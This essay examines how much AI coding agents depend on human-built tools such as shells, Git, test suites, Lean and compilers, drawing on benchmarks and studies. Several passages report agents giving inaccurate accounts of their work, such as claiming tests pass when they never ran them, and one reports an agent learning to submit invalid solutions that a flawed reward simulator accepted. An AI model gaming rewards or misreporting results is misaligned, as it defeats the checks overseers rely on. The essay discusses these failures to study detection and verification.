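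Telling the agent to be honest reduced wrong answers when it could see an error. After a permission error, they fell from about 15% to 6%. With incomplete data they didn't fall at all, because an agent that took its data to be complete had no problem to report. Reasoning before each action seems to help the agent notice such problems. When Kaynar and colleagues removed that reasoning, wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% with incomplete data.

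Clear error messages should help too, judging by the difference between `status: error` and `status: ok`. Shell commands can hide errors by accident:

```
pytest -q tests/test_prices.py | tail -1
```

Piping test output through `tail -n 1` prints only the last line. By default, Bash returns the exit code of `tail`, which is 0 even when a test fails. The printed line still shows the failure, but a harness that checks only the exit code would record a success. Running `set -o pipefail` first makes Bash return a nonzero exit code when a test fails.

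An agent's claims can be checked against the record of its tool calls without relying on the agent's honesty. Kaynar and colleagues' program looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and recalculates simple totals. If something doesn't match, the agent gets one chance to revise. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checks for other problems, such as answering a different question. Together they also raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%, but this took a lot of extra computation, since the second model ran 6.4 times in an average run of 11 steps.

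An earlier version asked the second model whether the answer was made up. The model rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones, so its rejections were little better than guesses. When the data was incomplete, the later version reduced wrong answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a total calculated from half the rows still matches the rows the agent received.

A coding harness could easily make a similar comparison because it already logs every command. If the agent claims in its closing message that all seven tests pass, a program can look for a test run after the last edit and read its result. This would catch cases where the agent never ran the tests, and also the more innocent case where it ran them, made one more small change and didn't run them again.

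## Work that has no compiler, test suite or version history

A program can check a coding agent's claim that all the tests pass because the project has tests to run. Many other kinds of work have nothing similar. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, called coding the perfect first job for language models. He said this was partly because code is text and partly because programmers had already built the surrounding infrastructure. For example, an agent that changes code can hand the result to an editor that displays diffs. Slides are graphics arranged in space, and Karpathy said, "There's nothing that shows diffs for slides. Someone has to build it."

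Patel doubted this was the whole explanation. He had tried to get models to rewrite transcripts and pick clips from them, which involves only text, and was disappointed by the results. His friend Andy Matuschak had tried to get models to write good flashcards, using examples in the prompt, further training and retrieval of relevant material, and was never satisfied. Karpathy agreed that text alone doesn't make a task easy. He suggested that code is more structured than prose, but said he didn't have a very good answer.

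These are two people's experiences with 2025 models, but they help distinguish a lack of readable diffs from a lack of automated quality checks. Git can track a text file of flashcards, and a diff shows every changed word, but Matuschak had no program that could distinguish good flashcards from bad ones. Slides have neither readable diffs nor such a program. Git can store a PowerPoint file and restore an old version, but `git diff` normally reports only that the two files differ.

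| Work | Can ordinary tools show what changed? | Can a program judge the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Code with tests | Yes | Partly |
| Flashcards in a text file | Yes | No |
| Slides | No | No |
| A proof written in prose | Yes | No |
| A proof written for a proof checker | Yes | Yes, for the theorem as stated |

### Edits that should cancel out

The broadest evidence on such fields comes from *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, by Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026). They tested 19 models on DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and weaving patterns.

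Grading edits in 52 fields would normally take 52 kinds of expert. The researchers avoided this by pairing each edit with its inverse. One of their documents is the ledger of Hack Club, a nonprofit. The model has to split the ledger into separate files by type of expense, and then merge those files back into one in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger. A full run works like this:

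1. The model receives a real document of a few thousand words, some related documents that it doesn't need, and one instruction.
2. In a new session, it receives its own result and the reverse instruction.
3. A program compares the reconstructed document with the original.
4. The next pair of edits starts from the reconstruction, including any mistakes in it. Ten pairs make 20 interactions.

Each field has its own comparison program. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Rewriting 200 grams of butter as 0.2 kilograms doesn't affect the score, but changing the amount to 800 grams lowers it. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 rate the similarity of documents in every field. On the harder comparisons, its ratings accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores.

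| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost an average of about 25% of the content, and the average across all 19 models was about 50%. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard in 11 of the 52 fields.

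Most of the damage came from large, sudden losses rather than the gradual decline that the averages suggest. Single round trips that lost at least 10 points accounted for more than 80% of the total, and about half of Claude Opus 4.6's runs included at least one. Weaker models mostly left things out, while the best models mostly kept every item but got some of them wrong. A user is less likely to notice the second kind of error, because two swapped amounts in a ledger are harder to spot than a missing page.

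Longer documents degraded more. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Removing the unneeded documents raised its score in the main experiment from 71.5 to 77.8. Edits that reorganized a whole document, such as splitting or sorting it into categories, caused more damage than local changes. Results were much worse in a small additional test of image editing, which fits Karpathy's point about visual work. None of the nine image models scored above 65 after a single round trip.

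The test is severe in that few people would let a model reorganize the same document 20 times without looking at it, and there is no human comparison. It is also lenient, because a model that carries out only half of an instruction has less to reverse. GPT-5.4 judged that about one step in six was only partly carried out. The test covers only reversible edits, so it can't show whether a model would write a good recipe.

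### Python without an interpreter

Python was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models handling Python files essentially without loss. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up from the same team, puts the average loss in Python at under 1%, compared with 19% to 34% for strong models across all fields.

In the main experiment, each model received the files as text and wrote out the changed files in one response. Python has interpreters, test suites and diffs, but the models couldn't use them to run the code or compare the new version with the old one. Execution feedback during the task therefore can't be what protected the Python files, which makes the result weaker evidence for Karpathy's explanation than it looks.

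Training is one possible explanation. Models have seen enormous amounts of Python, and developers can train them on programming tasks that a program grades. Laban and colleagues note that models tend to do best in fields where such grading is possible. If that is the reason, the interpreter and the tests improved the models' performance during training, before the experiment started. The study didn't test this, and a model trained on the same amount of Python without automatic grading might have done equally well.

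Python may also be easier to preserve. The models did better on highly structured, repetitive documents, such as chess games and descriptions of molecules, and worse on documents with a large, varied vocabulary, such as transit information. Each field also has its own edits and scoring program, so a ten-point loss may be worse in one field than in another.

Cuadron and Gupta's agents failed 3% to 6% of requests in Python even though they could run everything. This is consistent with the DELEGATE-52 result because the agents had to add new behavior that satisfied hidden tests, which is harder than preserving code through an edit and its reversal.

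### Why tools didn't help

Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models a basic harness that let them read files, write files and run Python. All four did worse with it, by about six points on average. If missing tools had caused the losses in the other 51 fields, the harness should have reduced them.

| Model | Final score without tools | Final score with tools | Edits made only by running code |
|---|---|---|---|
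| GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 | 39% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 | 10% |

The researchers suggest two reasons why the models did worse with tools. The models made roughly 8 to 12 tool calls per task and took in two to five times as much text, and models tend to do worse as their context grows. They also often used the tools to write out the whole document again, as they would have done without them. The models that more often edited with code lost less from having tools, although these were also the newer models.

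With tools, GPT-5.4 scored 5.1 points lower than without them after the first round trip, but only 3.2 points lower by the end. The tools therefore don't seem to have made errors accumulate faster. Something went wrong early in some runs, but the published averages can't show what.

The harness had no command for replacing a single passage, though Claude Code and most other coding agents have one. To change one amount in a ledger, a model had to write a script or reproduce the entire file, and it could accidentally alter something each time it reproduced the file. A better editing tool would probably help with small changes, but it might help less with the edits in DELEGATE-52, which are designed to rearrange most of the document.

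A more basic problem is that these tools let the agent act and observe but gave it no way to judge the result. Python can run a script that merges expense files, and the script will finish with exit code 0 even if it drops a category. The 52 scoring programs could detect the damage, but the agents didn't have them. An agent could have built a partial substitute, for instance by comparing the number of entries and the total amount before and after the merge. That would catch a missing entry, but not two swapped descriptions.

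Microsoft cautions in its follow-up that the harness doesn't represent commercial systems, which can add verification loops and tools for a particular field. The caution is fair, but the follow-up includes no measurements of a better system. The programmer Julien Danjou argues in *the hidden corruption tax of ai delegation* that software teams solved this problem for human workers long ago, with linters and automatic checks on every change, and should apply the same checks to AI. This works where checks exist, but a linter for recipes that only made sure every ingredient had a quantity would miss a wrong quantity, such as 800 grams of butter.

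The newest models in the study date from early 2026, and the losses are probably smaller with later ones. GPT-5.4 had a final score of 71.5, compared with 14.7 for GPT-4o, a model 16 months older. This improvement doesn't show whether tools help. Testing that would require the same model to make the same edits with a good editor, a readable diff and a check made for the field, and then with each of these removed in turn.

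### Building a diff for office files

In *StagedWorkspace*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) ran part of that experiment on office work. They built a version history for documents, spreadsheets and slides, including the slide diff that Karpathy had found missing.

Models search text easily, so harnesses often convert office files into text. The agent then reads the text copy but edits the original, so the copy can go out of date. If the agent changes cell B12 of a budget and searches the copy again, it may find the old number. Programmers rarely have this problem. StagedWorkspace handles it by storing a fingerprint of the original file with each text copy. When the original no longer matches the stored fingerprint, the system marks the copy as out of date and makes a new one.

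The system also compares the current files with the ones the agent started from. It lists changed lines in text files, changed rows and cells in spreadsheets, and changed slides in presentations. For formats it can't compare, it shows previews of both versions.

Hua and colleagues tested whether seeing these changes helps the agent, using 57 tasks from consulting, banking and law that required editing files. The system recorded the changes in every run, but in half of the runs the agent could not look at them before handing in its work.

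| Model | Score with changes hidden | Score with changes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.6 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.9 | 49.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 48.1 | 51.9 |

This comparison measures the value of a diff more directly than any of the Git experiments, because nothing else changed between the two conditions. All three models improved. But there were only 57 tasks, and the paper gives no margins of error for these differences. All three are also smaller, cheaper models, and stronger ones may keep better track of their own edits.

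A better workspace was not enough for some tasks. Hua and colleagues used a larger set of 452 tasks to compare agents that had access to the original files, the text copies or both. On 188 of these tasks, at least one model scored zero in all three conditions. They attribute these failures to poor planning, gaps in knowledge of the field and similar weaknesses.

A diff shows an agent what it changed, but not whether the change is good. Automatic checks of quality are harder to build, but researchers have built them for some narrow properties. *WordInferBench* (2026) uses Microsoft Word's programming interface to check whether an agent made the right change to a document and left everything else alone. This method suits formatting, which Word records exactly, but not qualities that Word doesn't record, such as whether a paragraph is convincing.

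*PPTBench* (2026) tests coding agents on rebuilding slides in editable form, and its examples show what a basic check can miss. One slide rebuilt by GPT-5.6 Sol passed the benchmark's initial check but had misaligned text and line breaks in the middle of words, and it scored about 77 out of 100. Another model's slide scored 95.5 even though all 13 colored shapes in a diagram had the wrong fill. A reader would see the first slide's problems immediately but might not notice the second's without the original for comparison.

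Scientific papers are an intermediate case because many scientists write them in LaTeX, which compiles a text file into a formatted document. The compiler catches syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, but can't detect false claims. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes a harness that limits each edit to a short passage, accepts the edit only if the paper compiles and passes a check on its evidence, and otherwise restores the last good version. In a test with planted faults, the harness preserved the rest of the paper every time, while the comparison method never did. Because the edits came from a prepared answer key, the test shows that the safeguard works but not how well a language model would do within it. The paper also leaves open whether the method would work outside LaTeX.

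### Olympiad proofs without tools

Mathematics allows a cleaner comparison than office work because a proof can take two forms. Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose, and other mathematicians read them for mistakes. They can also write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks every step.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly competition for high-school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together reached the silver-medal standard. People first translated the problems into formal language, and AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, which can check them automatically. It needed up to three days for a problem, while students have two sessions of four and a half hours for all six. At the time, it was reasonable to conclude that language models needed a proof checker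 to do mathematics at this level.

A year later, at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an experimental OpenAI model and an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think did better without a formal proof checker. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Both read the problems in ordinary language, wrote their proofs in prose and kept to the students' time limit. OpenAI's model had no tools or internet access. The competition's coordinators graded DeepMind's solutions, and three former medalists graded OpenAI's.

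Systems that used Lean also improved. The company Harmonic announced that its system had solved five of the six problems with formally checked proofs. By 2025, systems could reach a gold-medal score using Lean, but they no longer needed it to do so.

This is strong evidence against the broadest version of premise 6. A model can carry out a long argument, in which one wrong step can ruin the result, without any outside observation. Olympiad problems favor this kind of work because everything the model needs is in the problem statement or in general mathematical knowledge, so there are no hidden facts like the space in the price example. The problems are also short enough for a talented student to solve in an afternoon, and the models had trained on many earlier problems with known answers.

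The models also had no way to be certain that they had succeeded. People found that out afterwards by reading the proofs.

### What Lean checks

To use Lean, someone writes a precise statement of the theorem and then a proof. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and results that Lean has already checked. For example, someone simplifying −(*a* − *b*) in a long calculation can easily get a sign wrong. In Lean, the correct and incorrect versions look like this:

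```
example (a b : Int) : -(a - b) = -a + b := by omega
example (a b : Int) : -(a - b) = -a - b := by omega
```

The part before `:=` is the statement, which covers all integers *a* and *b*. `omega` is a command to search for a proof using a standard procedure for simple arithmetic. Lean accepts the first line but rejects the second with an error message, because the second statement is false. When *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, its left side is 1 and its right side is −1. A test suite could have missed the error by trying only cases with *b* = 0, where both versions are correct.

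Lean doesn't check whether the statement is the one the mathematician had in mind. Suppose someone declares variables to be natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) instead of integers. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so it defines 3 − 5 as 0. A theorem about subtraction may then be true in Lean but mean something different from what its author intended. A proof can also rely on additional assumptions, or contain the word `sorry`, which makes Lean accept a step without proof. Lean warns about `sorry` and can list every assumption behind a theorem, but a person still has to check the warnings and the list and, as with a software specification, read the statement and the definitions.

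### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. That is roughly one in eleven of the about 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

The Xena Project, a blog about Lean, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the 722 AI math manuscripts OpenAI released came with proof code that a computer can check. Around 400 did not. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that the notes published with the collection warned of possible errors in results that nobody had formalized.

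OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It withdrew them because a single sign error invalidated an argument in one and the other two relied on a related construction, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement.

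It isn't clear whether the three withdrawn manuscripts came with Lean code. They probably had no complete formal proof of their main results, because Lean would have rejected a step that depended on the wrong sign, much as it rejects the second line in the example above. But they could still have had Lean code that covered only part of the manuscript or proved a slightly different statement from the one in the text.

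Three withdrawals out of 722 also can't be treated as an error rate, because one day is far too short for anyone to read the collection carefully, and readers may find more mistakes later. The withdrawals don't show that the model reasons badly without tools, either. It produced a large body of new mathematics, and human mathematicians also make sign errors and sometimes publish them.

The withdrawals do illustrate the value of checking work even after it is finished. One mistake led to the withdrawal of three manuscripts because two of them relied on the same idea. Errors can therefore accumulate across papers much as they do across the steps of a long task.

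A late check also makes an unreliable model's correct results far easier to use, even though it doesn't improve the model's reasoning. Suppose a model attempts 4,000 problems and produces 400 correct proofs and 100 plausible but wrong ones. Without a checker, experts have to read all 500 closely to find the wrong ones. If the proofs are complete and formal, a computer can reject the wrong ones, and the experts need to read only the statements of the rest. Someone who asks a model for 500 flashcards or slides has no such checker and has to look through them all.

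## Whether agents need tools built by humans

People wrote the compilers, shells and version control that coding agents use, as well as Lean, which makes a model's proofs easier to trust. Even if agents need some outside check on their work, it doesn't follow that they need these particular tools, because they might manage with different ones or build their own.

To judge what would have happened if humans had never built version control, command lines or REPLs, we can look at how these tools shaped today's models and at what happens when AI systems build replacements for them.

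### Tools in the training text

A language model first learns by predicting text, and programmers' tools produced a lot of that text. A commit shows code before and after a change, with a message explaining it. A terminal session that someone pasted into a forum shows a command and what it printed. A model that learns to predict such text also learns something about what commands do.

Meta deliberately produced more text of this kind for its Code World Model. *CWM* (2025) describes how Meta ran 120 million Python functions and recorded the values of their variables after each line. Meta also had other language models work as agents on software tasks and turned 3 million of their sessions into training text. Meta kept the failed sessions because it wanted the new model to learn how a computer responds to commands, including bad ones.

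Meta got the raw material for this from tools built by humans. It needed tens of thousands of projects that would run, and set up many of them by reusing their instructions for GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests code automatically. It used Git histories to find older versions of projects, and issues and pull requests to find real bugs.

### Tools as a source of reward

Reinforcement learning uses the tools again, to determine which attempts count as successes. Under the standard rule for software tasks, given in *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026), an attempt earns a reward of 1 if all the required tests pass and 0 otherwise.

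Suppose the price import from the earlier example is a training task. One training step could go like this:

1. The training system makes eight copies of the project as it was before the fix.
2. The model attempts the task once in each copy. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
3. The system runs the tests on each result. Two attempts removed both the comma and the space, so they pass. The other six removed only the comma, so they fail.
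4. The system compares each reward with the average of the other seven.
5. It adjusts the model slightly, so that the text of the better attempts becomes more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely.

| Attempts | Reward | Average of the other seven | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that pass | 1 | 0.14 | +0.86 |
| Six that fail | 0 | 0.29 | −0.29 |

The adjustment applies to everything the model wrote in an attempt, including its commands. If attempts that run the tests before committing pass more often, the model gradually learns to run the tests. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

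Nobody has to read the attempts, so a company can repeat this step millions of times. But a weak test suite does lasting damage. If the two tests of `shipping` determined the reward, the version that charges for shipping on a $50 order would get the same reward as the correct one.

### If Git or the shell had never existed

Without Git, programmers would probably have used another version control system, as the Linux developers did before 2005. Having no version control would have harmed models more. Programmers would still have published their software, but mostly as finished releases. Comparing version 2.3 of the shop's software with version 2.4 might show a thousand changed lines without showing which three fixed the price import. SWE-bench could not exist in its present form, because each of its tasks comes from a pull request.

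Some of the training would still be possible. Meta based 55% of its agent sessions on real issues. For the other 45%, it damaged working code, for instance by swapping two variables, and asked an agent to repair it. This second method needs only a working program and its tests.

The shell also seems replaceable. An agent can start programs from a REPL, and in the experiment with `execute_code`, agents that did everything that way did not perform detectably worse. Text would be harder to replace. If programmers had worked only with windows and menus, the public record would contain far fewer examples of an action followed by its result, and models would have had less to learn from before reinforcement learning.

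It is much harder to imagine programming without any way to run a program than without Git or the shell. Running programs is a need inherent in the work, whereas people could have chosen other designs for the tools.

### Marcus's case for symbolic software

Marcus gives human-made software far more credit. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). In April, Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the code vindicated his long-standing view that neural networks need to work with symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules. He calls such hybrids neurosymbolic. He wrote that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling", which means training larger models with more data and computation.

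Marcus's main evidence is a file called `print.ts`. He describes it as a 3,167-line "kernel" at the center of Claude Code, made up largely of if-then rules, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He thinks Anthropic wrote it because a language model is too erratic when a pattern has to be exactly right.

*Inside Claude Code*, a guide to the source code, explains that `print.ts` runs Claude Code when another program controls it and there is no interactive screen. The file reads incoming messages and acts according to their type. For example, an `interrupt` message stops the current turn, and a `set_model` message switches to another model. Someone who opens Claude Code in a terminal and types a request normally uses a different part of the program.

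Claude Code is built around an agent loop in the file `query.ts`. *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces how all the ways of using the program lead to this loop. The model decides what to do next. The rules around it handle permissions, errors and long conversations, but they contain no method for finding, for example, a bug in a price import.

The 486 branch points don't indicate a reasoning system either, since any big program that handles many kinds of messages has many branches. *Claude Code Source Leak* (Vaughan, 2026) lists them as a measure of the code's complexity, alongside the finding that a large part of the code had no automated tests.

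Liu and colleagues also cite an estimate that only 1.6% of the code makes AI decisions, while the rest is supporting infrastructure. The model isn't part of that code, so the percentage doesn't measure how much the model contributes, even though Marcus could take it as evidence that conventional software performs nearly all of the agent's work.

Marcus's argument has a broader version that doesn't depend on `print.ts`. He counts running code as a use of symbolic AI, and coding agents run code. In *LLMs as Parts of Systems*, Brooker gives an example in which a model writes a line of Python to count the letter r in a word. With Python, the model can do letter counts that it gets wrong by itself, and much more cheaply than a better model could.

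Brooker doesn't see this as an alternative to scaling, however. He discusses Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", the view that general methods using a lot of computation eventually beat methods that build in human ideas about thinking. Giving a model an interpreter is compatible with this view because an interpreter doesn't tell the model how to think. The model can also get better at using the interpreter as the model grows.

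### Better models in the same harness

If Claude Code's own software were the main advance, a model should do much worse in a simple harness. Liu and Han (2026) tested this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by running seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the shell-only mini-SWE-agent. They also repeated many runs unchanged to measure how much scores vary by chance.

The table shows, for four of the models, how many of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified each one solved. Where there are several numbers, each is from a separate run.

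| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |

The differences between models are much larger than those between harnesses. On about 445 tasks, the pass rates with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points across four models. On the hard tasks, switching harnesses changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same harness.

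Scores have also risen with the minimal harness. SWE-bench lists mini-SWE-agent at 65% on Verified in July 2025, and by October 2026 the same harness with GPT-5.6 Sol was resolving 96.2%. The harness is a hundred-line loop around a shell, so it can't account for much of the rise, though contamination may account for part of it.

Claude Code's software doesn't help every model. *ShellBench* (2026) tested 59 combinations of model and harness on everyday tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 53.2% in Claude Code, 8.2 points below its average across five harnesses.

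These results are strong evidence against the claim about Claude Code's own rules. They are weaker evidence against Marcus's broader view, because every harness in Liu and Han's experiment had a shell. They also don't show that scaling made the models better, since models can improve through reinforcement learning with rewards from test suites that people wrote. Agents did only slightly worse when researchers stopped them from running code, which is better evidence that current models can do a lot without symbolic tools at run time, at least on SWE-bench.

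### Why the credit doesn't divide

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about harnesses. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, they argue that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice among similarly capable models. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in the same harness. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 55.4% when run in Claude Code instead.

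Liu and Han point out that most such comparisons rely on single runs, even though ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to 6 points. Some harnesses are also poorly connected to the benchmark. In one study they cite, a harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one.

Whether the harness or the model explains most of the differences between scores also depends on which models are tested. The harness will explain most of them if the models are about equally good, but not if the models range from weak to strong. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared systems across many benchmarks and found that the range of scores due to the model was 5.2 times the range due to the harness. This result can be correct even if a study of similarly capable models finds that the harness matters more.

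A deeper problem arises when the model and the tools need each other. Here are invented success rates for two models, with and without a shell:

| | No shell | Shell |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 2% | 6% |
| Strong model | 5% | 75% |

Replacing the weak model with the strong one and adding a shell raises the score by 73 points. The better model alone adds 3 points and the shell alone adds 4, so the remaining 66 appear only when both are present. Someone who starts with the strong model will credit the shell with 70 points, and someone who starts with the shell will credit the model with 69. These credits total 139 points, more than the actual gain of 73, because both include the same 66.

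Statisticians call the 66 points an interaction. Dividing them equally between the model and the harness would be a convention and wouldn't show how much each contributed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues count the interaction as part of the harness's effect when they compare the harness with the model. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, reports the interaction separately but also adds it to the harness effect to get a "harness share". Adding it to the model effect would be just as reasonable and would make the model look more important.

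The choice of harness can improve or worsen a model's results. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 14 percentage points more of the hard tasks than mini-SWE-agent. But with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode did 8 to 9 points worse than the other two harnesses because it didn't continue responses that had reached the length limit.

Training makes it even harder to separate a model's own ability from what its tools contribute. If a model was trained on millions of test results, its score without running tests still partly reflects what it learned from those results.

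### People without inherited tools

Another reply to Marcus is that people also depend on tools they didn't make. Few people could survive long in a forest without knowledge and equipment from others, and few programmers could write a compiler without using one. If needing inherited tools counts against a language model's intelligence, it should count against ours too.

The comparison has a weak point, because people collectively invented their tools, and small groups have lived in forests for generations using tools they made themselves. An AI agent that uses Git well has shown that it can use a tool people built, but not that a group of such agents could have created it. But people had centuries to develop their tools, and coding agents have existed for only a few years. Tools that AI systems have already started to replace are therefore more informative.

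### Models that predict what code will do

Instead of running code, an agent could use a model that predicts the result. *Debugging code world models* (2026) describes how such a model takes the current values of a program's variables and the next statement, then predicts the values after that statement runs. Repeating this step gives a predicted trace of the whole run.

Suppose the first attempt at `parse_price` receives the text `" $1,299.00"`, and someone has divided its single line into three:

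| Statement | Correct prediction |
|---|---|
| `a = text.strip("$")` | `a` is `" $1,299.00"` |
| `b = a.replace(",", "")` | `b` is `" $1299.00"` |
| `return float(b)` | `ValueError` |

A model that predicts this trace can find the mistake without running anything, but only if it has the information that the text begins with a space. Meta's Code World Model scored 94.3% on a benchmark for predicting the output of short Python functions. Meta hopes that such models could eventually trace programs that won't run, or work backward from a result to an input that would produce it.

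Predicting what a whole project will do is harder. Sun and colleagues wanted to train coding agents without containers, the isolated environments that hold a project with all its libraries. Containers for thousands of projects take up a lot of storage, and many projects never run in them. Their system actually carries out file searches and edits, but when the agent runs a program, a language model predicts the output and exit code. When the agent finishes, another model predicts the test report and the reward.

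Training Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on successful example runs from these simulators raised its resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 6.2% to 52.0%, and reinforcement learning with the simulators raised it to 55.0%. Simulated runs were about as useful for training as real ones. In a direct comparison using 5,700 example runs, the resolve rate was 52.2% after training on simulated runs and 51.4% after training on real ones.

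The simulators worked less well as a substitute during a task. MiniMax-M2.1 resolved 68.4% of tasks with real output and 60.2% with the best simulator. The comparison didn't include an agent with no output. Lin and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex lost only about a point without execution. False output may therefore be worse for a capable agent than no output, though the two studies used different agents and setups.

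The best reward simulator judged 77% of attempts correctly, and about 22% of the attempts it accepted were wrong. A weaker simulator judged attempts without reasoning first, and after about 20 training steps the agent had learned to submit short, invalid solutions that it accepted. Bad code can also pass real tests, but those results come from running the code, so the agent can't exploit a simulator's wrong guess about them.

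This only partly removes the need for human tools. The simulators learned from the output of real programs in real containers. They were also given the correct fix for each task, which the agent was not, and an entirely new kind of task might have no known fix. The final results on SWE-bench still came from running real tests.

A simulator also can't look up facts about a particular computer. In the earlier example with `datetime.fromisoformat`, a probe showed that the project used an older version of Python. Without that information, a simulator could produce a believable result for the wrong version. Premise 3, that the state of the machine determines what a tool returns, therefore doesn't hold with a simulator.

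### A C compiler written by agents

Agents can also replace a tool built by humans by writing a program that does the same job. In early 2026, Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler without internet access. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

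Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He wrote that the check has to be nearly perfect, because Claude will otherwise solve the wrong problem. The agents had outside help with nearly everything they needed to find out:

| What the agents needed to find out | What they could check against |
|---|---|
| Is the new compiler's own code valid? | The Rust compiler |
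| Does it translate small C programs correctly? | Existing test suites, including GCC's |
| Which part of Linux did it translate wrongly? | GCC, an established C compiler |
| Can it handle large programs? | Linux, the database SQLite and other real software |
| What have the other agents changed? | Git |

Git also kept the agents from doing the same work twice. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to the shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted the first claim and the other agent had to choose a different task.

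The agents needed GCC when they tried to compile the Linux kernel. A test suite has hundreds of separate failures, so each agent can work on a different one. Compiling the kernel was a single task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini therefore had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler the rest. If the kernel failed, the problem was probably in a file the new compiler had compiled, and recompiling some of those files with GCC narrowed the search. Each agent could search a different set of files.

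The compiler still needed GCC for some steps. Its own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished executable, were unreliable, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. On ordinary PC processors, Linux also starts with 16-bit code that must fit in 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that part. The agents' compiler also produces less efficient code with all its optimizations on than GCC does with optimizations off.

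Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the result. Willison quotes him calling it "a competent textbook implementation". That description fits the agents' training. They couldn't look anything up, but they had already learned much of what people know about compilers.

The project shows that agents can rebuild one major tool while they have the others. It doesn't show that they could have invented C, decided what a compiler should do or written the test suites. Most people who write compilers also use older compilers and other people's tests, so their work has the same limitation.

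The model mattered as well. Carlini had tried the project with earlier versions of Claude, and Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites. The compiler Opus 4.6 produced was the first that could also compile large real projects.

### A model on a bare machine

Suppose a current model had to start with a computer that has a RISC-V processor and no software. The model runs elsewhere, and a very small harness connects it to the computer. The harness can write numbers into the computer's memory, run instructions, and read back the memory and the registers, which are small storage slots inside the processor. People built the harness and the processor, but the model has no operating system, shell, compiler, test suite or Git.

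The model would first have to *find out whether it remembers the processor's instructions correctly*. It could write these two, given here as hexadecimal numbers:

```
00500513    put 5 in register a0
00750513    add 7 to register a0
```

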